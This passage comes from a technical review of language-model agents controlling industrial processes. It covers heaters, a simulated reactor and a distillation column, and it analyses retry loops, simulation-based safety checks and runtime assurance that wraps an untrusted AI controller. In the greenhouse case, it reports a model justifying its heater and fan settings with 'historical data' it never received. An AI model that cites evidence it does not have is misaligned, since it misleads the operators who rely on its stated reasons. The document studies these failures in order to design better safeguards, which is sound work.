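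A mismatch in this test means that at least one score differed, though the top option will often have stayed the same. The result still matters to engineers because it shows that a deterministic mode can work for one model and fail for another. The researchers' own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and they proved mathematically that large parts of it meet the standard. They also say that the standard does not cover correctness, so a system can meet it while producing wrong tokens every time.

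### Changes that no temperature setting removes

Hydari and Iqbal list further causes of variation, including updates to hosted models. When a provider replaces a model with a newer version, the scores themselves can change. If the name and interface stay the same and nobody tells the plant's staff, the first sign may be an unusual setpoint. Saving the seed doesn't prevent this change, because the seed only fixes the random draw. The plant can keep its own copy of the model or negotiate a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes.

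ASD's ACSC and its partners noted that the input can also change without anyone intending it. If a database returns the maintenance notes in a different order, the model receives a different text. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, and researchers have measured the effect of reworded prompts on agents that run sewer pumps.

Sensor readings cause the same problem in every cycle. If the level reading flickers between 1.80 and 1.81 metres, the PID controller's proportional term changes by 1 percentage point of valve opening, which an engineer can calculate in advance. The language model receives a different string of characters, and its design does not guarantee that a small change in a number produces a small change in the command. Conventional logic can also change abruptly. The high-level trip does nothing at 3.59 metres and shuts the inlet at 3.60, but an engineer chose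 and documented that threshold. The points at which a language model switches from "open" to "close" are unknown until somebody finds them by testing.

A live plant rarely gives the agent exactly the same input twice, because the time, levels, flows and record of earlier commands keep changing. An agent that always gives the same answer to the same input can therefore still behave differently from one hour to the next. This repeatability is mainly useful in tests and investigations, where engineers can supply the same text again.

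### A reactor model with a narrower spread of errors

More training can make a model's results more consistent across different situations. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to change the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. The model received the current and desired power and generated six numbers: a position, start time and speed for each of two banks of control rods, which absorb neutrons and so regulate the reaction. The simulator carried out this single command and returned the final power.

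The researchers trained versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each version in 2,000 new runs. The share of runs that ended within 5 percent of the desired power rose from 36.9 percent to 83.9 percent and 97.4 percent. The number of runs that missed by more than 10 percent fell from 771 with the smallest training set to zero with the largest. The variance of the error, a measure of its spread, fell about 500-fold.

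This variance covers 2,000 runs with various power targets, not repeats of a single request, so it cannot show how repeatable the model is. Lee and colleagues also do not state a sampling temperature. Their simplest comparison method, a fixed formula that multiplied the desired power change by a constant, always gave the same command for the same request, yet it came within 5 percent of the target in only 40.7 percent of runs. A version with six constants for different situations reached 75.8 percent.

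The best model met the 5 percent criterion in every run with a medium or large power change, but in only 86 percent of runs with a small one. Of its 53 misses, 52 came in the 75 runs where it moved both banks at the same time. The researchers say in one passage that the worst error was below 2 percent, which cannot be right if 53 runs missed by more than 5 percent. Elsewhere they report that one run in a hundred missed by at least 7.22 percent.

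Low variance also doesn't rule out a constant error. A controller that always ends 8 percent above the target has no variance. A power sensor that reads 8 percent low could cause this error even with a perfect model, and the tests included no faulty sensors or damaged equipment. Lee and colleagues claim reliability for the situations they sampled, but they regard safety as a property of the whole system and say it requires fault tolerance, fallback logic and formal verification, among other things.

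A further experiment showed how much the results depend on the situations sampled. The researchers trained a variant on two starting positions of the rods. From the usual position, 99.6 percent of runs ended within 5 percent of the target, compared with 90.3 percent from the mirrored position. Large errors returned in the mirrored runs, reaching 21.2 percent, even though the training data included that position.

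Even for the original starting position, where none of the 2,000 runs had an error above 10 percent, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about one in 670, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that made 288 such decisions a day would produce about three of these errors a week.

### What engineers gain from a repeatable model

If the tank overflows after a command from an agent that uses a repeatable model, an engineer can replay the decision, provided the plant logged everything that went into it: the model and software versions, the complete input text, the sampling settings, the seed and whatever the tools returned. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording tool outputs because a live database will have changed by the time anyone investigates.

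The engineer can then change one item at a time. If the log contains a level of 1.8 metres and the true level was 2.6 metres, the engineer can insert the true value and see whether the command changes. If it does, the sensor's error was enough to change the decision. If the model's outputs are drawn at random, a single changed command might be due to chance, and the engineer would have to run both versions many times to find out.

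Regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work, benefit in the same way. Suppose an update doubles the probability of a wrong "close" from 2 to 4 percent. Engineers who see only the sampled commands would need more than 1,100 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If the model runs repeatably and they can read its scores, they can compare the two versions' scores directly, and any difference comes from the update. At temperature zero, the commands alone would not reveal this change, because the top option is still the same. A test at temperature zero is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave when the plant later runs it at temperature 1.

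Gond and colleagues mention similar uses, including tests of large systems, audits and the search for bugs that appear only with certain batches. None of these uses shows that the model will respond well to an input nobody has tried. If the test set doesn't include a blocked outlet, for example, a thousand identical results don't show how the model would respond to one.

Engineers often guard against hardware faults by running three controllers and following the majority. Repeatability can weaken this protection, because three copies of the same repeatable model, given the same readings, will give the same answer whether or not it is correct. Catching the mistake requires something that works differently from the model, such as a second level sensor with its own trip.

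## A language model setting heater power in a laboratory

In July 2025, Vyas and Mercangöz, two engineers at Imperial College London, reported experiments in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* in which language models set the power of two small electric heaters with no PID loop in between. They ran the models at temperature zero with a top-p of 0.1, which leaves almost no randomness in the output. The models still made many mistakes, some because they answered slowly and others because they got the physics wrong. The check that should have caught the physics errors also relied on a language model.

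### Five parts and a limit on retries

The design splits an operator's job into five parts:

- The monitor reads the sensors and starts the procedure when a measurement leaves its permitted range.
- The action part, a language model, proposes a move, either a change of operating mode or a new setting.
- The simulation applies the proposal to a digital twin and returns the predicted result.
- The validation part compares that result with the plant's limits and, if it rejects the proposal, reports which limits the proposal would break.
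- The reprompting part puts the report into a new prompt, and the action part tries again.

If no proposal passes within a set number of attempts, the design gives control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator. Vyas and colleagues followed the same scheme in the mixing-tank experiments described earlier, which they published a year later.

### Finding a route back to normal operation

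In the first experiment, which involved no physical process, Vyas and Mercangöz generated random maps showing which operating states could follow one another. A real map for the tank might contain "filling", "holding", "stopped" and "draining", with a rule that the tank must stop before it drains. The model received the map, a faulty starting state and a normal target state, and had to name a valid route between them. Software can check such a route using only ordinary rules, by following it step by step and stopping at the first change that the map does not allow.

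The maps had between 4 and 25 states and up to 300 permitted changes. There were 20 maps for each of ten sizes, or 200 in total, although the figure in the abstract is 180. The ranges below are for the averages at each size.

| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route within five retries | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80 to 100% | 100% | 3 to 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70 to 100% | 100% | 2 to 3 seconds |
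| LLaMA, about 3 billion parameters | 25 to 95% | 30 to 95% | 4 to 37 seconds |

LLaMA found a valid route on 5 of the 20 largest maps at the first attempt, and on only one more after five rounds of retries. If each retry had been an independent attempt with the same 25 percent chance of success, six attempts would have solved about 82 percent of the maps. The retry prompts told the model to avoid routes it had already tried, but most retries repeated one of them.

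The two OpenAI models' perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a standard search algorithm finds the shortest route on such a map every time, almost instantly. GPT-4o's routes were on average up to half a step longer than the shortest. A language model could be more useful where faults are described in ordinary words and nobody has listed them all in advance, but the random maps didn't test that. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) advises against using this type of system where a rule base already covers the problem.

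### Two heaters and a fan

For the second experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz used two small teaching boards, each with a heater and a temperature sensor. A fan blew on one of them throughout to imitate a fault. The model had to keep the average temperature of the two heaters at a target by choosing a power for each, between 0 and 0.3 watts, to apply for 30 seconds. One check tested whether the proposed powers would bring the average closer to the target, and another tested whether both were within the limits.

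Results on the boards varied with the room and the starting temperatures, so the researchers also built a simulation of the heaters. They paused the simulated heaters to allow for the time the language model needed to answer.

They measured control quality with the time-weighted mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the target, with each reading counted for as long as it lasted:

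error = Σ |e_i|·Δt_i / Σ Δt_i

Here e_i is the distance from the target in degrees and Δt_i is the length of the interval. The root mean square error, in the last column, gives more weight to large deviations.

| Controller | Where | Time-weighted error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | Hardware | 0.76 | 1.14 |
| GPT-3.5 | Hardware | 1.03 | 1.26 |
| PID | Simulation | 0.21 | 0.33 |
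| GPT-3.5 | Simulation | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o | Simulation | 0.82 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simulation | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Simulation | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion parameters | Simulation | 2.12 | 2.45 |

The abstract claims "similar performance" to PID control. This is defensible on hardware, where GPT-3.5's error was 35 percent larger than PID's by the first measure and 11 percent larger by the second. But the claim fails in simulation, where GPT-3.5's time-weighted error was about three times PID's and GPT-4o's was about four times PID's.

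The simulation is the fairer comparison, because every controller faced the same disturbance. If anything, it favoured the language models, since it paused while they generated their answers. On the real hardware, PID's error rose from 0.21 to 0.76, probably because of the room and the varying starting temperatures, and a disturbance of that size makes any two controllers look more alike. The table also gives only one figure per controller and no measure of spread, so part of the gap on hardware could be chance. The paper's conclusion is more careful than its abstract and describes PID as optimal where delay matters.

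An average error of 0.6 degrees might be fine for heating a room, but PID did better with a few arithmetic operations per cycle. The process was also slow and had a single target, as Vyas and Mercangöz point out.

### A check with the same wrong physics

The researchers published examples of the models' reasoning. In one, the model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it calculated the temperature rise without subtracting the heat lost to the room.

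They also compared a model's temperature forecasts with a proper solution of the heater's equations. Between 3 and 30 seconds, the true temperature rose by about half a degree, but the model's forecast rose by 3.7 degrees. The forecast climbed at a steady 0.14 degrees a second, roughly the rate of a heater near full power that lost no heat. After 30 seconds it was 3.3 degrees too high, several times the average control error in the table above.

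In the full design, a digital twin predicts the result of each proposed action. For the heaters, however, the published prompt for the temperature check has a language model calculate the temperatures after 30 seconds and decide whether they are closer to the target. The prompt also mentions a validation tool but does not describe it. If the model doing the check makes the same mistake as the model that proposed the action, it can approve a command that has the opposite of the intended effect.

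The heater data in the prompts imply that a heater at 32.5°C in a 20°C room loses about 0.23 watts. At a power of 0.2 watts, it therefore cools by about 0.4 degrees in 30 seconds, but a calculation that ignores heat loss predicts that it warms by 3 degrees. If the target is 35°C, a check based on that calculation accepts 0.2 watts as a good correction, even though the heater moves further from its target.

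### The heaters kept warming during each answer

On hardware, the 53 recorded decisions took 34 seconds on average, ranging from 11 to 73 seconds. In the simulation, decisions took 12 seconds on average, but one took 93.

During each wait, the real heaters stayed at the power set by the previous command. According to the same heater data, a heater that starts at 27°C and stays at 0.3 watts warms by about 2.5 degrees in 34 seconds and by 4.5 degrees in 73 seconds. By the time the new command arrives, the heater is no longer at the temperature the command was meant for.

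Retries lengthened the delay. Each new prompt contained the latest sensor readings, which no longer matched the model's predictions from earlier in the same decision. Vyas and Mercangöz think this mismatch led to more rejected proposals, and every rejection gave the heaters more time to drift. On hardware, GPT-3.5 needed 39 retries for temperature and 20 for power limits, compared with 19 and none in simulation.

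An earlier experiment by the same two researchers suggests that delay can matter more than accuracy. In Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, the model only had to switch a heater off above 27°C and on below 25°C for 40 minutes. GPT-4 gave the right command at the first attempt 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was so slow that it made only 128 decisions, about one every 19 seconds, and the temperature was outside the range for 1,337 seconds, compared with 949 seconds for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was right more than 99 percent of the time, but the temperature was still outside the range for 1,174 seconds, longer than with GPT-3.5.

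The 2024 paper reports the best control result for GPT-4o-mini, with an average deviation of 0.077 degrees from the middle of the range. That figure is misleading because the temperature was at least one degree from the middle for 931 of the 2,400 seconds. The average can be that small only if readings above and below the middle cancelled each other out.

Delay can also make a sound control rule unstable. Suppose an agent controls the tank's valve with the proportional rule from the first section. It reads the level, takes T seconds to answer, and leaves each command in place until the next one is ready. Each command then acts on a reading that is one full interval old, so the distance x from the resting level changes from step to step like this:

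x_(n+2) = x_(n+1) − kT·x_n

The constant k is how fast the level changes per metre of error. With Kp at 100 percent per metre, an error of one metre changes the inflow by 20 litres a second. That moves the level by 0.01 metres a second, so k is 0.01. Deviations die out if kT is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At T = 34 seconds, kT is 0.34 and the level settles after a few swings.

If the engineers want tighter control and set Kp to 400 percent per metre, a PLC that responds in 50 milliseconds still works well. With the agent, kT becomes 1.36, and a deviation of 10 centimetres grows into a lasting swing of almost 20 centimetres to either side, limited only by the valve's end positions. This happens even though every command follows the rule correctly. An agent that takes half a minute to answer therefore needs a lower Kp, which makes it slow to correct a disturbance.

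### What retrying can achieve

Suppose that a proposal is bad with probability p, and that the checker accepts all the good proposals and misses a share m of the bad ones. An attempt then yields an accepted good proposal with probability 1 − p and an accepted bad one with probability pm. In the remaining cases the checker rejects a bad proposal and the model tries again. The share of bad proposals among the accepted ones is

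pm / (1 − p + pm)

With p = 0.1 and m = 0.05, this is 0.005 divided by 0.905, or about 0.55 percent. For an agent that makes 288 decisions a day, the check cuts bad commands from about 29 a day to one or two.

The number of retries does not appear in the formula. If p and m are the same at each attempt, a proposal accepted on the fifth retry is as likely to be bad as one accepted on the first attempt. More retries only reduce the chance that no proposal is accepted and the plant has to switch to its fallback. Here that chance falls from 9.5 percent after one attempt to less than one in a million after six. The accepted commands become safer only if the model makes fewer mistakes or the checker misses fewer of them. With the same checker and a model that is wrong half the time, 4.8 percent of the accepted proposals are bad.

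In practice p changes between attempts. Feedback can lower it. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 corrected 107 of its 169 rejected commands. But feedback can also have little effect, as with LLaMA on the large maps. In the mixing-tank experiments of Vyas and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini reacted to a faulty sensor by choosing a bypass, although the normal route was still usable. Retrying succeeded in only a third of the runs that needed correction.

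The miss rate m does not distinguish random misses from systematic ones, which are a more serious problem. If m is 5 percent, the checker could have a one in 20 chance of missing any given bad proposal. A second checker with the same miss rate and independent errors would then reduce the misses to one in 400. But the checker could instead miss the same 5 percent of bad proposals every time, because they involve something it does not calculate. Running the same check again would not catch any of them.

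If a checker ignores heat loss, for example, m equals 1 for any mistake that depends on it, and the formula reduces to p, as if there were no check. A stuck level sensor has the same effect on a digital twin that starts from the sensor's reading.

Retrying makes errors that the checker cannot detect more common among accepted commands than among the model's original proposals. Suppose 45 percent of proposals are good, 50 percent contain an error the checker can detect, and 5 percent contain one it cannot. The loop rejects the 50 percent and retries until one passes, so 10 percent of accepted commands are bad. Only a check that covers what the first one ignores, such as a simulation that includes heat loss, can remove these errors.

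### When the retries run out

Neither experiment included the fallback from the five-part design. In route planning, the software selected the last route after five retries, whether or not it was valid. In heater control, after a fixed number of attempts, it applied the available action that ranked best on the same temperature predictions that the checks used.

Applying the model's last output after every retry had failed was harmless with heaters limited to 0.3 watts. In a plant, it would bypass the safeguard in the cases where the safeguard had found a problem. On the largest maps, LLaMA had no valid route in 14 of 20 cases after all its retries, so applying the last route would send 14 invalid plans to the equipment. A fallback would send none, but the plant would then run on the fallback most of the time, and the model might not be worth using. For the heaters, the obvious fallback was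 the PID controller, which had a smaller error than any of the models.

Limiting the number of attempts also doesn't limit how long a decision takes. The tank with the blocked outlet had 80 seconds before the trip, so a decision that took 73 seconds would only just arrive in time, and one that took 93 would be too late. Vyas and colleagues' mixing-tank design adds a time limit, after which a safety system takes over. In their 2026 tutorial, they also suggest limiting how often the same kind of failure may recur. This rule would have stopped LLaMA early, when it kept returning to rejected routes.

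### Later tests, still with older models

The models in the heater experiments all date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations old by late 2026. Later closed-loop tests used models of similar age or slightly newer, and none of them establishes how a current frontier model would control the heaters.

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used GPT-4o to control a 100-watt heater and a fan in a small greenhouse containing a living plant. The model followed the target temperature reasonably well from the prompt alone. Access to past data or to a prediction model changed how it used the heater, but did not reliably reduce the error. Unlike a PID controller, the model could also take instructions in plain language. When the researchers asked it to use the fan less, fan use fell in every version, though some versions then followed a falling target less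 closely. A related comparison, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), likewise describes language models as flexible, but credits model predictive control, a conventional method that optimises a forecast, with robustness.

In one case, the model had to warm the greenhouse air from 28.4 to 31°C, using an earlier experiment in a database as its guide. The database query failed, but the model still set the heater to 75 percent and switched on the fan, which is the greenhouse's main means of cooling. It justified this with "historical data" that it had never received. Both settings were within their permitted ranges, so no check of limits would have caught the mistake. Rasheed and colleagues note that the mistake is visible in the log, but someone has to read the log before the command takes effect.

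Average response times have fallen. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to choose among five heating and cooling levels for a simulated room. Its commands matched an expert rule in 96.7 percent of 1,500 cases, with an average response time of 3.8 seconds. GPT-4o matched the rule in 93.1 percent of cases and averaged 4.5 seconds, while DeepSeek-V3 matched it in 98.5 percent and averaged 6.3 seconds. The researchers did not test real hardware, and they say the slowest responses, which matter most for meeting a deadline, still need to be measured.

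Their safeguard is also much stronger than most plants could build. The checker calculates the expert rule's answer and rejects anything else, and when the retries run out, the software applies the rule's answer, which is a proper fallback. But if the tests followed the published algorithm, the room received the rule's command at every step, whatever the model proposed, so the design explains why the model's temperature curve closely matched the rule's. A plant with such a rule could run it directly and save the four seconds. Wang and colleagues plan to replace this check with a predictive digital twin, which would not have the right answer in advance and could therefore miss bad proposals.

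The Imperial group has moved away from letting a model set heater power. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues call language models "unsuitable as direct controllers" because they are stochastic, and leave the fast loops to conventional control. The heater results support the same conclusion for other reasons, since the models had trouble with delay and heat loss even at a sampling temperature of zero. A newer model would probably make fewer physics mistakes or hand the calculation to a tool. It would not necessarily answer faster, because models that reason at length generate more text for each command.

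## A simulation check on a language model supervising a distillation column

In the heater experiments, a language model did part of the checking, so it could approve a command using the same wrong physics that had produced it. A program that solves the process's equations avoids this problem. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, used a digital twin to test a language model's remedies for a clogged pipe in a mixing module, and Vyas and Mercangöz made simulation part of their loop of proposals and retries. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, went further by measuring how often such a check stopped harmful commands and how often it stopped harmless ones. The work is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, and the distillation column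 exists only as a simulation.

### The column and four ways of running it

The simulated column, known as Column A, is a standard test case in control research. It separates a mixture of two liquids over 40 stages. Vapour rich in the more volatile component rises to the top, where a condenser turns it back into liquid, and the less volatile component collects at the bottom. Under the specification, the more volatile component should make up 99 percent of the top product and 1 percent of the bottom product.

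The controllers adjust two flows, reflux (the condensed liquid returned to the top of the column) and boil-up (the vapour that a heater sends up from the bottom). Changing either flow affects both products. With boil-up fixed, a change in reflux affects the top product about 36 times as strongly as it does when a second controller adjusts boil-up to keep the bottom product constant. Two PID loops that each control one product therefore interfere with each other.

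Rosenthal compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Who sets the two purity targets | What moves reflux and boil-up |
|---|---|---|
| PID | Nobody: they stay at the specification | Two PID loops |
| Predictive control | Nobody: they stay at the specification | Model predictive control |
| Unchecked agent | A language model, every five minutes | The same predictive control |
| Checked agent | A language model, subject to a simulation check | The same predictive control |

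Model predictive control uses a model of the process to forecast how a series of moves would affect the products. It picks the series with the best balance between accuracy and effort, makes the first move, then repeats the calculation. Rosenthal's version uses a linear approximation of the column around one operating point, which becomes less accurate as the column moves away from that point. Across five scenarios at the normal operating point, its total error was about a seventh of PID's.

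The agent works in the supervisory layer and never moves a valve. Every five minutes, ordinary code puts the compositions, flows, feed conditions and accumulated error into a prompt. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, returns two targets and a reason. Fixed rules reject impossible answers, such as a top target lower than the bottom one, and the model can then revise its answer up to twice. If both revisions are also rejected, the software keeps the last accepted targets.

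### Thirty minutes of simulation before each command

In the checked configuration, the software tests every proposal before the targets reach the predictive controller:

1. It copies the current state of the column.
2. It runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. The predictive controller works normally in this simulation, and the feed keeps its present flow and composition.
3. It compares the result with nine constraints. They cover the purity of both products, the amount of liquid at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the actuators.
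4. If the simulation stays within all nine, the targets go to the controller. Otherwise the software substitutes the last targets that passed, and logs how far the proposal was from each limit.

The software also rejects a proposal if the simulation fails to produce a result. If it rejects the first proposal, the run ends because there is no earlier target to substitute. The check does not use a language model, so the same column state and proposal always produce the same outcome.

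Rosenthal's plant is itself a simulation, so the copy matches it exactly. The experiments can show whether the check's logic works when the copy is perfect, but not how much protection the check gives when the copy is slightly wrong, as it would be for any real plant.

### Reaching a target and holding it

Rosenthal measured control quality with the integrated absolute error:

IAE = ∫ |e(t)| dt

Here e is the distance between a product's composition and the specification, as a fraction, and time is in minutes. A product that stays one percentage point off for an hour has an IAE of 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. Unlike the time-weighted error in the heater experiments, the IAE is not divided by the duration, so it can only be compared between runs of the same length.

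The main tests used 16 abnormal combinations of feed flow and feed composition, with ten runs of each. Rosenthal compared the error that 95 percent of runs stayed below.

In half the tests, the column received an unusual feed while reflux and boil-up were still at their normal settings, and the controllers had to bring the products to specification. The unchecked agent's error in these tests was 58.55, compared with 162.08 for predictive control alone. In the other half, the column started on specification and the feed then changed. Predictive control did better in these tests, with an error of 0.38, about a tenth of the agent's 3.90.

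Both results make sense because the same predictive controller moved reflux and boil-up in each case, and the agent could only change the controller's targets. Intermediate targets can help the controller on the way to a distant operating point, where the linear approximation is poor. When the column is already on specification, the current targets are right, and almost any change makes things worse.

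The agent's success in reaching targets calls for some caution because roughly 416 of its 800 runs in that half failed to finish. Rosenthal repeated the tests with a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, which completed only 33 of 800 such runs, and declined to treat those 33 as confirmation. The first model's completed runs deserve some of the same doubt. Rosenthal also didn't test predictive controllers that adapt to the operating point or use a nonlinear model, which might have closed the gap without a language model.

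The poor result on disturbances is better supported, though how poor it is depends on the model. Nemotron completed 653 of 800 runs, and its error was about 1.7 times that of predictive control. In a smaller test at the normal operating point, Rosenthal placed the DeepSeek agent directly above the PID loops. After every feed disturbance, the agent did worse than the same PID loops with fixed targets. When the feed flow rose by 20 percent, for example, the median error was 1.02 with the agent and 0.33 without it.

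### A target that drifts in acceptable steps

The largest errors in the disturbance tests occurred when the language model adopted a disturbed value as its new target. For example, if a higher feed flow raises the volatile component in the bottom product from 1 percent to 2, the target should stay at 1. In some runs, the model changed the target to match the disturbance, which left the predictive controller with little to correct. The composition moved further, and five minutes later the model changed the target again. In one unchecked run, the volatile component ended up at 69 percent of the bottom product.

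This happened in six of ten runs at one operating point. At another point, the model followed the top product downwards in five of ten runs. The table gives the errors at these two points after a 20 percent rise in feed flow.

| Operating point | Measure | Unchecked agent | Checked agent | Unchecked agent, clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom product drifts | Median IAE | 6.40 | 0.49 | 0.126 |
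| Bottom product drifts | Worst IAE | 11.46 | 0.77 | 0.126 |
| Top product drifts | Median IAE | 2.41 | 0.51 | 0.100 |
| Top product drifts | Worst IAE | 9.48 | 0.60 | 0.100 |

In the first case, the check rejected 23 of 120 proposals, which cut the worst error from an average of about 19 percentage points over the hour to about 1.3.

The check didn't stop the drift from starting. The early proposals moved the target only slightly, and each one passed all nine constraints because the simulation kept that target constant for 30 minutes. The danger came from the targets the model would choose later, which even a longer simulation wouldn't have included.

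By the time the check rejected a proposal, the last accepted target had also drifted. Substituting that target kept the column from getting much worse but didn't return it to the specification. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined, with or without the check, came back to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification during the hour. In an earlier round of tests, the check rejected some of the model's attempts to return to the specification, in one case because the simulated path included an impossible negative flow. Such attempts made up 7 of the 48 rejections at the two operating points in that round, but none of the 47 in the later round.

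### Why most rejections involved the specification itself

Rosenthal then ran the checked agent at four operating points, with five scenarios at each point and ten runs of each scenario, for 200 runs in total. The software rejected 590 of 1,839 proposals, almost a third. Of these, 534 broke an upper limit of 99 percent on top purity, the same value the specification requires.

Someone could easily set a limit like this for the tank by mistake. If the setpoint is 2.0 metres and the check rejects anything that takes the level above 2.0, the smallest ripple triggers a rejection. In the column, the controller's normal response to several disturbances left the top product 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points too pure. Excess purity may waste energy, but an excess this small is hardly dangerous.

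Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 rejections by their effect:

- In 318 cases, the model had proposed something other than the specification, and the software put the specification back.
- In 221 cases, the model had proposed the specification, and the software rejected it and then substituted the same values.
- In 51 cases, there was no earlier target to substitute and the run ended.

The 534 and the 318 overlap heavily, because one figure counts the broken limit and the other counts the outcome. At least 263 rejections belong to both groups. In these, the model had proposed a harmful departure from the specification, and the check rejected it for a tiny excess of purity that the specification would also have caused. The plant got a better target, largely by luck. (The 318 presumably also include the 47 rejections at the two drifting operating points, although the substitute there had itself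 drifted away from the specification.)

The check still improved control, though by luck. At the normal operating point, after a 20 percent fall in feed flow, the median error was 0.198 without the check and 0.061 with it. The software accepted the specification in the first cycle and rejected every later proposal, so from then on the language model had no influence on the plant and an operator could get the same result by switching the model off.

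At the operating point with the lowest feed flow, the same limit made the plant unusable. In all 50 runs, the agent first proposed the specification, the simulation exceeded the purity limit by about 0.05 percentage points within six seconds, and the run ended. Without the check, the agent had performed well at this operating point, with a median error of 0.079 after the feed flow rose.

Rosenthal would prefer to fix this by setting the target slightly inside the limit, by at least as much as the controller normally overshoots, but the preprint doesn't test this. Rosenthal also acknowledges that the check's perfect detection rate is less informative than it looks, because the simulation used for the check also determines which proposals count as unsafe.

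### Temperature settings and one more line in the prompt

Before the main experiments, Rosenthal tested sampling settings on Nemotron in 225 runs of a simple scenario at the normal operating point. With step-by-step reasoning off, the error was close to zero at temperatures up to 0.6, rose sharply at 0.8, and became erratic at 1.0. With reasoning on, results were good even at 1.0. For Nemotron, Rosenthal chose a temperature of 0.3, where the errors in ten runs were identical to seven significant figures.

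DeepSeek ran at a temperature of 1.0, with reasoning on. Rosenthal had turned reasoning off for the first round of each decision, but the hosting company's software didn't apply the setting. The two models therefore differed in both temperature and reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

The drifting target appeared with both models and at different temperatures, so random sampling alone doesn't explain it. Rosenthal traced it to the prompt. The model's instructions were to minimise the IAE, but they didn't specify whether the error meant the distance from the original specification or from the model's latest target. One added instruction removed the ambiguity. In new runs without the simulation check, the drift fell from six in ten runs to none at one operating point and from five in ten to none at the other.

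With the new prompt, all ten runs at each operating point followed numerically identical paths, still at a temperature of 1.0. Random sampling had affected the outcome only while the prompt could be read in two ways. Ten runs is a small sample, though, and a system that fails one time in four would still succeed ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. Rosenthal also didn't try the new prompt on Nemotron or repeat the full set of disturbance tests with it, so nobody knows how much of the tenfold gap to predictive control would remain.

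The clearer prompt took one extra line and reduced the error more than the check did. But somebody had to discover the misunderstanding before writing that line. The check limited the damage without requiring anyone to know the cause, which is the main reason to have one.

### A simple mechanism around an untrusted controller

Engineers have protected physical systems from untrusted controllers in this way for decades. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Without needing to work out what was wrong with the pilot, an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

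The general name for this approach is runtime assurance. The main controller is untrusted, and can be a person, a neural network or a language model. A simpler mechanism, which engineers can verify, monitors the system's state and changes the controller's command when safety requires it. Engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they replace the main controller. If that controller is a language model, neither randomness in its outputs nor an update from its provider would weaken the safety guarantee, provided that the mechanism and its assumptions still hold. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

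Rosenthal traces the column's check to the Simplex architecture of the late 1990s, which switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one when the system nears its safe limits. Researchers who train software by trial and error use a similar mechanism, called shielding, to block unsafe actions during training. Rosenthal also discusses Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), who build the protection into the control structure instead. They assign language-model agents to individual control loops and use fixed priorities to resolve every conflict between constraints, whatever the models output. They demonstrated this on a single ventilation system.

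A valid guarantee requires more than checking that the plant is within its limits now. Suppose the tank's inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the outlet is blocked. If the valve is fully open, the level will rise 10 centimetres before the valve closes. At 3.55 metres, the level is still below the 3.6-metre limit, but no command can prevent it from exceeding that limit. Hobbs and colleagues define the safe set as the states from which a controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. It is smaller than the set of all states within the limits.

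Rosenthal's check doesn't establish such a set. It simulates 30 minutes under the proposed targets but doesn't simulate the substitute to see whether it is safer. In the 221 cases in which the software applied a specification it had rejected, the substitute was the specification that had just failed the test. The experiments support the claim that the check kept large errors from growing at two operating points, which is weaker than the preprint's claim that it guarantees a bounded envelope around the agent.

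### The barrier condition

Control barrier functions offer a way to prove that a system stays in its safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a plant with the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

where x is the state of the plant, u is the command, f describes how the state changes on its own, and g describes the effect of the command. Engineers then choose a function h(x) that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. The barrier condition is

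dh/dt = ∂h/∂x · (f(x) + g(x)·u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the plant may approach the limit quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets close. At the limit, h may not fall any further.

For the tank, h can be the remaining distance to the trip point, 3.6 − L, where L is the level in metres. If α(h) is 0.01·h per second, and the valve responds almost at once, the condition limits the inflow in litres a second to

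inflow ≤ outflow + 20·(3.6 − L)

At 2.0 metres, with the pump drawing 10 litres a second, the limit is 42 litres a second, more than the valve can deliver. At 3.5 metres, it is 12. If the agent then asks for a fully open valve and 20 litres a second, the filter admits 12. If the outlet has blocked, the filter admits 2.

Because the filter picks the permitted command closest to the requested one, it leaves harmless commands alone:

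minimise |u − u_requested|² subject to the barrier condition

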